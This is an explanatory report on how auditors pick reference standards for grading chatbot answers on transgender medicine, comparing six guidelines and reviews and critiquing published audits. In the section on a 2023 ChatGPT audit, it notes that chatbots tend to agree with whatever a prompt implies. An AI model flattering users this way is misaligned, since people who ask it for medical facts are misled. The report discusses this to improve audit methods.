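# Choosing a reference standard for grading chatbot answers on transgender medicine

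## What it means to grade a chatbot against a reference standard

Researchers who test chatbots on medical questions grade the answers against a reference standard, which is a source or procedure they treat as correct. The standard may be a clinical guideline, a review of the research, a law or a panel of doctors. Researchers use it to write an answer key that lists the acceptable answers to each question, and a chatbot's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the key. In transgender medicine, the choice of standard is disputed because the bodies that have examined the field disagree about what doctors should do, especially for patients under 18.

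An auditor has to decide what the right answer is before grading a chatbot's reply, and auditors who use different standards can grade the same reply differently. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether puberty blockers, drugs that pause puberty, are safe for a 13-year-old. The chatbot replies that serious side effects are rare, that doctors do not fully know the effects on fertility, and that a specialist team can consider the drugs together with the child and the parents. An auditor using the interim advice released in November 2026 by the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), Australia's medical research agency, would probably mark the reply correct. The agency's committee recommended the drugs as an option for some young people and, as QNews' *Australia's peak medical research body backs puberty blockers for trans youth* reported, found serious adverse events to be rare.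 A second auditor, using the review that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in May 2025, would object that the reply plays down the risks and leaves out psychotherapy, which the review promotes as first-line treatment, according to Dawson (2025) in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Report on Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*. A third, using the rules in a place that bars the treatment, might fail the reply for describing an option the family does not have.

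### The idea in diagnostic testing

The term "reference standard" comes from the study of medical tests. To find out how well a new test detects a disease, researchers give patients both the new test (the index test) and the best test already available (the reference standard). A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reserve "gold standard" for a reference standard with 100% sensitivity and specificity.

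Few reference standards are perfect. *QUADAS-2* (2022), a tool for judging the quality of accuracy studies, explains that accuracy estimates assume a perfect one, so every disagreement counts as an error by the index test. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the reference test detects 90% of them and correctly clears 95% of the other 800. It will label 220 people ill, 180 of them rightly and 40 wrongly. A new test that never errs will agree with the reference on only 180 of those 220, so its measured sensitivity will be 82%. A new test that repeated every mistake of the reference would score 100%. Methodologists call this distortion reference standard bias. A larger sample does not remove it because, as Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a confidence interval describes only random error, not systematic error.

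In a chatbot audit, the chatbot serves as the index test and the answer key as the reference standard. If the key contains an error, a chatbot loses a mark for answering correctly and gains one for repeating the error.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues collected the methods that statisticians have proposed for evaluating tests without a gold standard. Most of them transfer poorly to grading chatbots against disputed guidelines. Correction methods adjust the result algebraically, but they require the reference's error rate, and nobody knows what share of a disputed guideline is false. Latent class analysis estimates the unobserved truth from the pattern of agreement among several tests. It requires an assumption about how the tests' errors are related, and models with different assumptions can fit the data equally well but give different answers. This problem is worse when the guidelines come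 from medical bodies that read the same studies and cite one another. A composite standard combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance. If the guidelines conflict, the choice of rule (majority, most recent, most cautious) would determine the answer key. With an expert panel, the answer key would depend instead on who was chosen for the panel.

Auditors could easily repeat the mistake of discrepancy analysis, in which researchers apply a third test, the resolver test, only to the patients on whom the index test and the reference standard disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that methodologists advise against it because it produces biased estimates. An auditor who rechecks the key only where a chatbot contradicts it does much the same, leaving errors that the chatbot and key share unexamined. The most modest remedy, an agreement study, is probably the most useful here.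 It reports how often two tests concur, and even a guideline's critics can accept a finding such as "The chatbot agreed with this guideline on 80% of items."

*QUADAS-2* also has a separate check for whether the reference standard measures the thing in question. For example, laboratories that culture urine to diagnose an infection use different cut-offs for a positive result, and so define the infection differently. Likewise, a list of the treatments a health service funds may contain no mistakes but still be the wrong answer key for a question about side effects.

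### The steps of an audit

Auditors of health chatbots now usually choose questions, write an answer key, put the questions to the chatbots, rate the answers and summarise the ratings. Many report their work under the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) checklist. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* describes CHART as stressing full reporting of the models, prompts and reference standards. An audit can meet the requirement on reference standards by naming the one it used, without justifying the choice.

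The reference standard is often used to write the questions as well as to grade the answers. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, an audit on root canal treatment, used two professional societies' guidelines for both. The questions then match the answer key, but they leave out any topic the guidelines omit. The HHS review devotes one of its five parts to psychotherapy, so questions drawn from it would cover different topics from questions drawn from a guideline mainly about hormones and surgery.

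Diagnostic researchers fix the reference standard independently of the index test because someone who knows the test's result may interpret the reference differently. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, on vegetarian and vegan nutrition, graded answers against "reference-answer anchors" defined beforehand. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* lists building its reference framework after collecting the responses, which does no harm as long as the people who built the framework had not read them.

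That audit put 61 English-language prompts to five chatbots in single turns, meaning one question and one answer. Auditors need to record exactly what they tested, because one chatbot name can cover different underlying models over time. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* lists the provider, the displayed model name, the access route and plan, and the dates. The nutrition audit also recorded where its researchers sent the queries from, which matters more when the correct answer depends on local law.

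The bacterial vaginosis audit had clinicians score the answers independently, measured how far they agreed, and settled the differences by consensus. High agreement among raters shows that they applied the key in the same way, but it is no evidence that the key is right.

The auditors then reduce the ratings to a few figures. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* cautions that such figures describe outputs from a defined period and are not permanent rankings. Some auditors also want to report bias, which can mean a consistent lean in one direction or unequal treatment of groups. Auditors measure a lean against the reference standard, so a different standard may shrink or reverse it. To check for unequal treatment, they can present the same question as coming from members of different groups and compare the replies, which relies much less on a reference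 standard.

### Gender dysphoria and its treatment

The NHMRC defines gender incongruence as a difference between a person's gender and the sex recorded at birth, and does not class it as a mental disorder. Gender dysphoria is the significant distress that some people with incongruence experience. The distinction matters for an answer key because the NHMRC's advice on puberty blockers covers young people with incongruence whether or not they are distressed.

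Medical transition means using puberty blockers, hormones or surgery to change sex characteristics. Blockers suppress the body's own sex hormones by acting on gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH) signalling. According to Head Topics' *NHMRC interim advice says puberty blockers can remain an option*, doctors have used them since the 1970s or 1980s for children who enter puberty too early, and since the 1990s in transgender medicine. In hormone treatment, patients take testosterone or oestrogen to develop some characteristics of the other sex. Surgery alters the chest, genitals or other parts of the body.

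Guidelines tend to tie puberty blockers to physical development rather than age. In its summary of the standards of the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), *Caring for Transgender and Gender-Diverse People* (Dakkak, Kriegel and Tauches, 2023) gives the starting point as Tanner stage 2, when the first visible signs of puberty appear. Girls usually reach this stage between about 8 and 13, and boys between about 9 and 14. Clinics that offer hormones to minors have typically started them in the mid-teens, and most patients who have surgery are adults. Blockers are therefore the treatment most likely to be under discussion for the 13-year-old in the parent's question.

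### Four kinds of document

The candidates for a reference standard differ in purpose. A systematic review finds and appraises all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance, and reports what is known. A clinical practice guideline goes further and recommends what clinicians should do, weighing the evidence along with harms, costs and patients' values. The Australian advice involved both steps. A systematic review covered the research on puberty blockers, and then a committee of 18, including four people with personal or family experience of gender services, turned it into recommendations.

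A government-commissioned review has no fixed form. The HHS review began with an executive order that gave the department 90 days to publish, and it combines an appraisal of the evidence with arguments about ethics and practice. England's Cass Review examined the evidence and made recommendations for the National Health Service (NHS). Not every document a government requests belongs in this class. An Australian minister requested the NHMRC's work, but it is a guideline because the committee followed a guideline method and graded its recommendation.

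National policy sets what a health service will provide or what the law allows. For example, AusPATH's *Statement on NHS England Interim Clinical Policy* quotes NHS England as saying that puberty blockers were not available as a routine treatment option for young people with incongruence or dysphoria. British ministers also sought the Commission on Human Medicines' advice on an order to restrict private and European prescriptions of the drugs for under-18s with these conditions. Officials can change such rules without new research, and don't have to change them when a guideline changes. In Australia, *Landmark review backs puberty blockers for Australian youth* (Wisbey, 2026) reports the new national advice alongside Queensland's pause on hormone treatment for minors and the Northern Territory's decision to stop funding blockers and hormones for children. The advice does not bind either government.

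### Certainty and strength in GRADE

Much of the argument over these documents uses terms from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization, the Cochrane network of systematic reviewers and the NHMRC all use. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* describes GRADE as covering two separate processes: rating the certainty of the evidence in a systematic review, and rating the strength of a recommendation in a guideline.

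Certainty is the reviewers' confidence that an estimated effect is close to the true one. They rate it high, moderate, low or very low separately for each important outcome, so one treatment may have different ratings for mood and bone density. Under *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws such as bias in the studies, inconsistent results or wide margins of error, and may raise it for an effect that is very large or grows with the dose.

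Each level of certainty has its own wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives examples in which a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably" reduces it at moderate certainty and "may" reduce it at low certainty, while its effects are "very uncertain" at very low certainty. An auditor can check a chatbot's wording against the rating for an outcome. If the rating is low, a chatbot overstates the evidence by writing that blockers "improve" the outcome, and misstates it by writing that no evidence exists.

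Even the meaning of "low certainty" depends on the reference text. The NHMRC tells the public that it means uncertainty about the precise size of some benefits or harms. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* gives a stronger definition, that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. A reply that puberty blockers might turn out to have no benefit is easier to defend under the stronger definition.

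A certainty rating also depends on a value judgment about how large an effect must be to matter. Guyatt and Zeng's group give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia, where pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers who ask only whether the drugs save any lives need not mark the evidence down for imprecision. If they ask whether the drugs save enough lives to matter and set the threshold at 10 per 1,000, they must mark it down, because the range includes effects smaller than that. With a threshold of 5 they need not, because the whole range is above it.

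Strength of recommendation is how firmly a panel advises an action. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), panels make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a weak, or conditional, one when the balance is less clear. They consider benefits, harms, burdens, certainty and patients' values. For whole populations, they also consider cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. When certainty is low, the recommendation will be conditional except in special circumstances, but the panel may still conditionally favour a treatment, conditionally oppose it, or accept either course.

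WPATH's standards fit this scheme less well. The scorecard accompanying Dakkak and colleagues' summary has a "No" for whether the guideline grades its evidence by quality, so an auditor who wants a certainty rating needs another source for it.

### Five kinds of question

Whether a question can have a single key depends mostly on what kind of question it is.

| Kind of question | Example | Where an auditor would look |
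|---|---|---|
| Settled physiology | Can testosterone treatment replace contraception? | Physiology and recorded pregnancies |
| State of the evidence | How certain is it that puberty blockers improve mental health? | Systematic reviews, outcome by outcome |
| Recommended action | Should a 13-year-old with gender dysphoria start puberty blockers? | A clinical practice guideline |
| Rule in force | Can that child get them from a public clinic in Queensland? | Current law and health-service policy |
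| Value judgement | Is relief now worth an uncertain risk to fertility? | No document settles it |

The question of whether people can rely on hormone treatment as contraception has one right answer, which is no. The treatment lowers fertility, but doctors have reported pregnancies in people taking it. An auditor can grade a chatbot's answer to this question without taking a side on anything else.

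Questions about the state of the evidence can often have a single key as well, if the auditor specifies the outcome, the threshold and the date. Reviewers who disagree about treatment still agree a fair amount about the evidence. The HHS review found the quality of evidence on the effects of any intervention to be low, and the NHMRC's committee rated the overall certainty for puberty blockers as low, though they disagree about what to do in response. Where reviewers rate the same outcome differently, the auditor has to accept more than one rating or state whose rating the key follows.

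A question about a rule in force has one correct answer for each place and date. The answer key goes out of date quickly (Dawson counted 27 US states with bans in May 2025), and the prompt has to include where the family lives.

A single answer key fails for questions about recommended action, because competent bodies give incompatible advice. An auditor can instead ask what WPATH or the NHMRC recommends, but that tests whether the chatbot can report a document, not whether the advice is good. Conditional recommendations are hard to grade even against one guideline. The Australian committee made its recommendation conditional partly because different patients may reasonably choose differently, so a key of "yes" or "no" would misrepresent it. The key would have to describe the conditions and the shared decision.

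Value judgements have no answer key. When an answer depends on them, an auditor can still check its facts and whether the chatbot presented one way of weighing the risks as a medical finding.

The parent's question about the 13-year-old belongs to several of these kinds at once. By asking what is "safe", the parent is partly asking which harms researchers have found and how sure they are, and an auditor can mark that part of the reply against systematic reviews. The parent is also asking how much risk is acceptable, which reviews can't settle, and most parents who ask this want to know whether to go ahead. An auditor who gives the reply a single mark has to answer all of these questions on the parent's behalf. Grading each part separately limits the dispute to the parts where the auditor has to choose a standard.

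## What the competing documents recommend

Six documents are the main candidates for a reference standard. Medical societies wrote two of them, the WPATH standards and the Endocrine Society guideline. Two are commissioned reviews, one for England's health service and one by the US health department. The Swedish and Finnish health authorities issued the other two. Only the two society documents cover adults as well as minors, so an auditor can't use the other four to grade answers about adult care.

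### Issuers, dates and present status

WPATH, an international association of health professionals, social scientists and lawyers, published the eighth edition of its Standards of Care (SOC-8) in September 2022, ten years after the seventh. The 18 chapters cover adults, adolescents, children before puberty and several smaller groups, including intersex people and people in prisons or care homes. SOC-8 has no legal force of its own. WPATH calls the criteria in SOC-8 clinical guidelines and allows clinicians to depart from them if they explain the departure to the patient and record it. Reasons for departing include a patient's unusual circumstances, a research protocol and a lack of local resources.

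WPATH's *Standards of Care Version 8* page stated in August 2026 that the edition is complete and that small addenda may follow when new data affect particular recommendations. LGB Courage Coalition's *The Weekly News Roundup* (2026), an advocacy newsletter critical of WPATH, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission and four states sued WPATH over the document in a federal court in Texas in June 2026, alleging that WPATH had misled families about the evidence. WPATH maintains that the suit is retaliatory and lacks merit, according to *Recent Developments in Gender Medicine* (2026) from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that also opposes WPATH's approach. In August 2026 Assigned Media's *TWIBS*, an opinion column on a transgender news site, described WPATH's motion to dismiss, in which WPATH argues that it publishes non-binding guidelines for doctors and makes no statements to consumers.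 The eighth edition was still the latest on 3 December 2026, when Assigned Media published *Experts in Trans Healthcare Gather in Mexico City*.

The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, issued its first guideline in 2009 and replaced it in 2017. The guideline covers hormone treatment for adolescents and adults, with some advice on surgery, and like SOC-8 it is advisory. *Impact of Early Medical Treatment for Transgender Youth* traces the adolescent recommendations to the Dutch model, in which clinicians considered puberty blockers at 12, hormones at 16 and surgery after 18. The society kept this sequence but based the start of blockers on physical development instead of age. In May 2025 HHS still named this guideline and WPATH's as the two most influential in the United States.

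In 2020, NHS England commissioned the paediatrician Hilary Cass to carry out the Cass Review, and she delivered her final report in April 2024. The report covers services for children and young people in England and makes 32 recommendations, most of them to the NHS. The recommendations take effect only when the NHS or ministers act on them. The review was a one-off commission, so a new edition is unlikely.

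HHS published *Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* on 1 May 2025, made minor corrections two weeks later, and released a final version with peer reviews in November. An audit that uses the review should specify the version. In the May text, HHS states that the review "is not a clinical practice guideline" and makes no legislative or policy recommendations. The review is addressed to policymakers, clinicians and families, and it excludes the treatment of adults.

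Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, a government agency, revised its advice on puberty blockers and hormones for minors in February 2022 and published full guidance that December. The guidance makes recommendations to clinicians and to the regions that run Swedish health care, but isn't a law. Finland's Council for Choices in Health Care (COHERE), which works under the health ministry, recommends which treatments belong in publicly funded care. It issued its recommendation on minors in June 2020. In May 2025, HHS presented the Finnish, Swedish and British guidance as the high-quality guidelines in the field.

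### The recommendations side by side

The wording of these documents varies in strength. Both societies use "we recommend" for stronger advice and "we suggest" for weaker advice. COHERE mostly sets out what clinicians may consider and under what conditions. HHS says it does not make formal recommendations, so its column in the table gives the conclusions that come closest to advice.

| | SOC-8 (2022) | Endocrine Society (2017) | Cass Review (2024) | HHS review (2025) | Sweden (2022) | Finland (2020) |
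|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puberty blockers for minors | Available from Tanner stage 2 if the patient meets all criteria | "Suggest" for eligible adolescents once puberty has begun | Only within research | Against: clinicians "should refuse" disproportionately risky treatment | Within research, otherwise only in "exceptional cases" | Case by case, after specialist assessment |
| Hormones for minors | No minimum age; several years of incongruence expected first | "Recommend" after a team confirms persistence and capacity, usually by 16; earlier for compelling reasons | Possible from 16, with "extreme caution" | Against, on the same grounds | Same restriction as for blockers | Before 18 only if identity is lasting and dysphoria severe |
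| Surgery for minors | Chest surgery possible; phalloplasty not recommended | "Suggest" delaying removal of gonads or uterus to 18; no fixed age for chest surgery | No recommendation | Against, on the same grounds | Chest surgery restricted like the drugs; genital surgery for adults only | Not part of treatment |
| Psychological assessment | "Recommend" a comprehensive assessment before any medical treatment | Diagnosis and capacity confirmed before treatment | Holistic assessment, including mental health and autism screening | Criticises brief assessments in US clinics | Specialist assessment | Specialist assessment at one of two university hospitals |
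| Role of psychotherapy | Support where needed; "recommend against" conversion therapy | Support where needed | Standard psychological treatment for distress and other conditions | "Noninvasive alternative" to medical transition | Psychosocial support | First-line care, with psychosocial support |
| Adult care | Hormones and surgery, on one professional's opinion | Hormones, monitoring and surgery | Outside scope, apart from follow-through services to 25 | Not covered | Separate guidance | Separate recommendation |

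Each cell condenses several pages, and even a careful summary can change a detail, so an auditor should write the answer key from the original text. *Caring for Transgender and Gender-Diverse People*, the summary of SOC-8 for family doctors, lists at least 12 months of hormone therapy as a condition for "gender-affirming interventions" in adolescents. SOC-8 applies that condition to a list of operations. Removal of breast tissue is not on the list, and WPATH adds that whether a patient takes testosterone should not rule that operation out. The summary also calls the loss of bone density on puberty blockers reversible, while WPATH, in its chapter on adolescents, asks for more study of both the loss and its clinical importance. An auditor who worked from the summary could mark a chatbot wrong on both points for reporting SOC-8 correctly.

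### Puberty blockers and hormones

None of the six documents supports giving puberty blockers or hormones to a child who has not started puberty, so an auditor can use one answer key for all of them on this point. *Legislation restricting gender-affirming care for transgender youth* describes the approach in the Endocrine Society guideline and WPATH's earlier standards as stepwise, moving from the most reversible treatment to less reversible ones. SOC-8 keeps the rule that puberty must have started before these treatments begin, because WPATH thinks the experience of puberty may be important for how some young people's gender identity develops.

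After puberty begins, the societies treat blockers as an ordinary option for patients who qualify. *Medical decision-making competence regarding puberty suppression* describes their purpose as giving an adolescent time before deciding on hormones, preventing distress over physical changes, and in some cases making later surgery smaller or unnecessary. Cass doubted that blockers serve the first purpose, because nearly all patients who start them go on to hormones.

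WPATH's criteria for adolescents are stricter than critics and supporters often suggest. A clinician should recommend medical treatment only if the patient asks for it and meets every condition that applies. The gender incongruence must be marked and sustained. The patient must be mature enough to understand the decision and know treatment's effects on fertility. Clinicians must have addressed, though not necessarily resolved, any mental health problem that could obscure the diagnosis, affect consent or interfere with treatment. Parents take part in the assessment and treatment unless this would be harmful or isn't feasible.

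How long the incongruence must have lasted depends on the treatment. WPATH considers it important to establish "several years" of persistent incongruence before hormones or surgery. It accepts a shorter period before puberty blockers, because waiting several years would defeat the purpose of pausing puberty. A chatbot that gave one figure for all these treatments would misreport the WPATH document.

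Minimum ages cause a similar problem. SOC-8 sets no minimum age for hormones. WPATH's 2012 edition set the minimum at the age of majority, which it took as 16 in some European countries, and a draft of SOC-8 suggested 14. The Hospitalist said the final text stopped short of the draft's lower ages. HHS says the same text eliminated nearly all the recommended minimums, and attributes the change to political pressure. Both descriptions can be accurate because they compare the text with different earlier versions. The right answer to "What is WPATH's minimum age for hormones?" is that there is none, and a chatbot that replies "16" is probably repeating the 2012 edition.

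The Endocrine Society ties hormones less closely to age than many summaries imply. It recommends them once a team has confirmed that the incongruence persists and that the patient can consent, which it expects most adolescents to be able to do by 16. It also recognises compelling reasons to start earlier. *Impact of Early Medical Treatment for Transgender Youth* lists as reasons possible harm to height and bone density, and the isolation of a teenager whose body stays childlike while classmates mature. It adds that only minimal data support starting earlier.

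Both commissioned reviews are more cautious than the societies, but they disagree with each other. Cass concluded that clinicians should offer blockers only under a research protocol, and she supported a trial. HHS argues that randomised trials of blockers or hormones, even if feasible, might conflict with established ethical standards for research on human subjects. Cass also left hormones available from 16 if there is a clear clinical reason not to wait until 18. HHS gives no age under 18 at which it considers them appropriate. A chatbot that groups the two as "reviews that oppose treatment" misrepresents Cass.

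In some cases, the same answer fits all six documents. Suppose a 15-year-old has felt gender incongruence for eight months and asks for testosterone. HHS would oppose it, Cass would have the patient wait until at least 16, and the Swedish and Finnish criteria would exclude someone with such a short history. SOC-8 would also lead a clinician to hold off, because eight months is well short of its standard of several years. For patients with a shorter history, it proposes other support, including drugs to stop menstruation. The Endocrine Society guideline would require a clinical team to confirm first that the incongruence is persistent, which would be difficult after eight months. A reply advising the family not to start testosterone yet would therefore be consistent with every document, though for different reasons.

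The documents disagree most about a patient who meets every condition in SOC-8. One example is a 13-year-old whose incongruence dates from early childhood, whose distress has grown with puberty, and who has supportive parents and no other psychiatric condition. WPATH and the Endocrine Society would support puberty blockers. The Finnish text allows them after assessment, and the Swedish exception is meant for patients like this one. Cass would allow them only within a research study, and HHS would have the clinician refuse.

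### Why "ban" is the wrong word for Sweden and Finland

Neither Sweden's nor Finland's guidance bans medical transition for minors, though news reports and campaigners on both sides often say the two countries have banned it. Even HHS, which cites European policy in support of its own conclusions, writes that health authorities have "restricted access" to the treatments.

The Swedish board judged in 2022 that, for adolescents with gender incongruence as a group, the risks of puberty blockers and hormones currently outweigh the likely benefits. Its main reasons were the lack of reliable evidence on safety and effect, reports of young adults who had detransitioned, and an unexplained rise in referrals, especially of girls. It wanted clinicians to provide the treatments within research studies, which did not have to be randomised trials. Outside research, it allowed them in "exceptional cases",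 chosen by criteria closer to the original Dutch protocol, which emphasised incongruence that began in childhood.

In 2021, before the national revision, Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm decided not to start any more minors on these drugs outside research. International coverage sometimes presented this one hospital's decision as a national ban, which probably explains part of the confusion.

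Finland allows treatment in narrow circumstances rather than generally presuming against it. COHERE recommends starting with psychosocial support, therapy to explore gender where needed, and treatment for any psychiatric disorder. If a child's identification with the other sex began before puberty and the distress worsens once puberty starts, doctors can refer the child to the university hospital in Helsinki or Tampere. Specialists there may start puberty blockers case by case. They may consider hormones before 18 if satisfied that the identity is lasting, the dysphoria is severe and the patient understands the consequences of lifelong treatment. COHERE excludes surgery for minors, so "ban" is most accurate there, although the recommendation governs public care and creates no criminal offence.

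The two policies also differ, although the phrase "the Nordic approach" suggests a single policy. Sweden wants treatment to normally take place within research, while Finland relies on assessment at two hospitals. Sweden also left some room for chest surgery on adolescents, which Finland did not. A fair key for "Did Sweden ban puberty blockers?" would accept "no, but it restricts them to research and exceptional cases", reject an unqualified "yes", and mark down a reply that Sweden "offers" the drugs without mentioning the restriction.

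### Surgery

The documents agree most closely on genital surgery for minors, which five of the six discourage, rule out or in practice leave until adulthood. The Endocrine Society suggests waiting until 18, or the local age of majority, for operations that remove the gonads or uterus. Finland and Sweden reserve genital surgery for adults, and HHS opposes all surgical transition in minors. Cass made no recommendation about surgery because the NHS did not offer it to under-18s.

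SOC-8 is the exception. WPATH advises against phalloplasty, the construction of a penis, before 18 because the operation is complex and has a high rate of complications. It sets no such limit for vaginoplasty, the construction of a vagina. It concludes that some adolescents may benefit from having a vaginoplasty before 18, citing small studies in which adolescents functioned better and had less dysphoria afterwards. It also describes the outcome data as limited and calls for assessing whether the patient can follow the aftercare and understand the effects on reproduction and sexual function.

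An auditor needs to read the explanatory text here as well as the numbered statements. The statement on prior hormone therapy lists phalloplasty among the operations for adolescents, so on its own it appears to permit phalloplasty after 12 months of hormones. The advice against phalloplasty comes several paragraphs later.

The documents are more evenly divided on chest surgery. WPATH accepts it for minors if an experienced multidisciplinary team considers it appropriate. The Endocrine Society suggests basing the decision on the patient's physical and mental health, since it found too little evidence to set an age requirement. Sweden restricts the surgery for minors, and Finland excludes it. Because the WPATH and Endocrine Society recommendations are compatible, an auditor using either one would probably mark the same replies to an adolescent's question about mastectomy as correct.

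### Assessment and psychotherapy

All the clinical guidance calls for a psychological assessment before medical treatment, including the guidance that critics call permissive. WPATH recommends a "comprehensive biopsychosocial assessment" of every adolescent who seeks treatment. The assessment covers the development of the patient's gender identity, family and social support, other mental health or developmental conditions, and the patient's ability to make the decision. WPATH notes that no studies have followed the long-term outcomes of young people treated medically without such an assessment, and it warns that treatment with little or no assessment has no empirical support. If a chatbot claims that WPATH endorses hormones for teenagers on request, an auditor can use WPATH's own text to mark the claim wrong.

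As part of its complaint, HHS alleges that US clinics don't follow even WPATH's criteria, and that some leading clinics complete the assessment in one two-hour session. These are claims about what clinics do, so SOC-8 can't be used to check them. A chatbot might correctly say that the standard requires a thorough assessment and still mislead a parent about what happens at a particular clinic.

The documents differ over what psychotherapy is for. HHS calls it a noninvasive alternative to hormones and surgery. COHERE makes psychosocial support and therapy the first line of care, which medical treatment may later follow for a few patients. Cass recommends the standard psychological and drug treatments for distress and for conditions such as depression, alongside any medical pathway. WPATH and the Endocrine Society see therapy as support that some patients need, and WPATH recommends against making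 it a precondition for treatment.

HHS acknowledges a weakness in its position, a "dearth of research" on psychotherapy for gender dysphoria in young people, which it blames partly on critics who label such therapy conversion therapy. It cites stronger support for psychotherapy as a treatment for conditions that often accompany dysphoria, such as depression. A chatbot that told parents "therapy is proven to resolve gender dysphoria" would therefore fail under the HHS review too.

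WPATH recommends against any therapy that aims to bring a person's gender into line with the sex recorded at birth, but it allows a therapist to explore what lies behind a young person's feelings about gender without a preset goal of changing or promoting a particular identity. An auditor could use this position as a common answer key on whether open-ended exploration counts as conversion therapy, since COHERE recommends such exploration and HHS defends psychotherapy against that charge. The documents still disagree on whether therapy should replace medical treatment or accompany it.

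### Adult questions and other gaps

Four of the six documents can't be used to grade answers to most questions about adults. HHS excludes adults as a separate topic. Cass considered people over 18 only in proposing that youth services continue to age 25, so that patients would not move to an adult clinic at a vulnerable point. Sweden and Finland cover adults in separate documents, which an auditor would have to name and date separately. A chatbot that cites the Cass Review to tell a 30-year-old that hormones are available only with extreme caution has applied the review to a patient outside its scope.

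WPATH's requirements for adults are much lighter than those for adolescents. The incongruence must be marked and sustained, but the patient doesn't have to be severely distressed. Clinicians should exclude other explanations, such as an acute psychotic episode, and check that the patient can consent. A mental illness doesn't rule out treatment unless it impairs the patient's ability to consent to treatment or go through with it. One qualified professional's opinion is enough, whereas earlier editions required two. For patients who want their testicles or ovaries removed, WPATH suggests considering at least six months of hormones first.

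Even the two societies disagree about whether an adult needs a diagnosis to start hormones, a question a user could easily ask. The Endocrine Society recommends that clinicians confirm the diagnostic criteria before treatment. WPATH asks for a formal diagnosis only in places where patients need one to get care. An auditor who combined the two into a "society consensus" would have to choose one position or accept both answers.

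Other gaps affect smaller groups. In its chapter on institutions, SOC-8 recommends that prisoners receive hormones without undue delay and by the same standards as everyone else. The two commissioned reviews offer no comparable guidance. For adults who want to detransition, SOC-8 recommends assessment by a multidisciplinary team and support whatever their reason. WPATH acknowledges that this advice rests mainly on case studies and expert opinion. When a document doesn't address a question, the auditor should leave the item out of that document's key, because scoring the omission as disapproval would assign the issuer a position it hasn't taken.

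### Positions of other bodies since 2024

Other organisations' positions span the same range, and most are close to one of the six columns. In March 2025, medical societies from Germany, Austria and Switzerland published a guideline that allows blockers and hormones for adolescents after individual assessment, which is close to SOC-8 and the Endocrine Society. The German Medical Assembly, a congress of doctors' representatives, asked in May 2024 for blockers to be limited to controlled research, which is close to Cass. France's society for paediatric endocrinology published a consensus in December 2024 that largely follows the Endocrine Society, and the country's national health authority issued guidance in July 2025 for adults only. The conditional Australian advice of November 2026 is closest to the Endocrine Society's "suggest". The European Academy of Paediatrics makes the child's best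 interests the primary consideration, according to *Gender Reassignment and the Role of the Laboratory*, but this principle is too general to match a single column. In the United States, the American Psychological Association backed access to treatment for minors in February 2024, in line with SOC-8. By contrast, the American Society of Plastic Surgeons recommended on 3 February 2026 that chest, genital and facial surgery be delayed until at least 19, as Gender Clinic News' *Silent treatment* (2026) reported. The society's position on surgery is close to Finland's. Gender Clinic News, a newsletter critical of youth transition, presents the policy as advice against "gender medicalisation" in general, but the recommendation it quotes covers only operations. It also reports that a past president of the society said in July 2026 that "a cogent argument" exists for a minimum age of 26, which is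 his own view and not the society's policy.

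## How published audits chose their standard and what they found

Researchers have published only a few audits of chatbots on transgender medicine. Most audits took their standard from WPATH, the Endocrine Society or clinicians who treat transgender patients. Most also tested models that developers have since replaced, so their scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots, but their methods show the choices an auditor faces.

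### Audits graded against society guidelines

In 2023, plastic surgery researchers gave ChatGPT 95 recommendation statements from SOC-8 and recorded whether its replies agreed with them. Seventy replies (74%) agreed, 25 (26%) were neutral and none disagreed. Twelve replies named WPATH. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT sometimes cites WPATH's recommendations and may be useful for educating patients about surgery.

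The audit can't show whether ChatGPT could have given the recommendations unprompted, because the researchers supplied them. Chatbots tend to agree with what a prompt implies, which is known as sycophancy, and one that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The researchers could have tested for this by adding a reversed version of each statement, for example that clinicians should treat adolescents without assessing them. A chatbot that always agreed would then have been right on half of the 190 items.

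The neutral replies are also hard to score. ChatGPT agreed with 74% of all the statements, but with 100% of those on which it took a position. Some of the neutral replies may have been better than agreement, since agreeing firmly would overstate WPATH's weaker recommendations. The total also mixes disputed advice with advice that few doctors would question, such as offering cancer screening to transgender people who have the relevant organs.

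One of the researchers, the surgeon Loren Schechter, helped write SOC-8. He knew the text well, but he had an interest in seeing chatbots endorse it. Raters who had not helped write it would have made the count more convincing, especially when a vague reply could be rated as either agreement or neutrality.

In *Assesing the proficiency and alignment of ChatGPT 3.5 responses with guidelines*, Tekin, Ertürk and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 with 20 questions based on guideline recommendations and on what patients often ask. They graded the answers on a four-point scale for compatibility with SOC-8 and the Endocrine Society guideline. Eleven answers were compatible, nine were compatible but insufficient, and none was partly or fully incompatible.

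The insufficient answers were mostly about treatment. Six of the eight questions on hormones, adverse effects and long-term care received an insufficient answer, compared with three of the other 12. A patient deciding whether to start hormones needs the missing details, so the lack of incompatible answers is less reassuring than it sounds.

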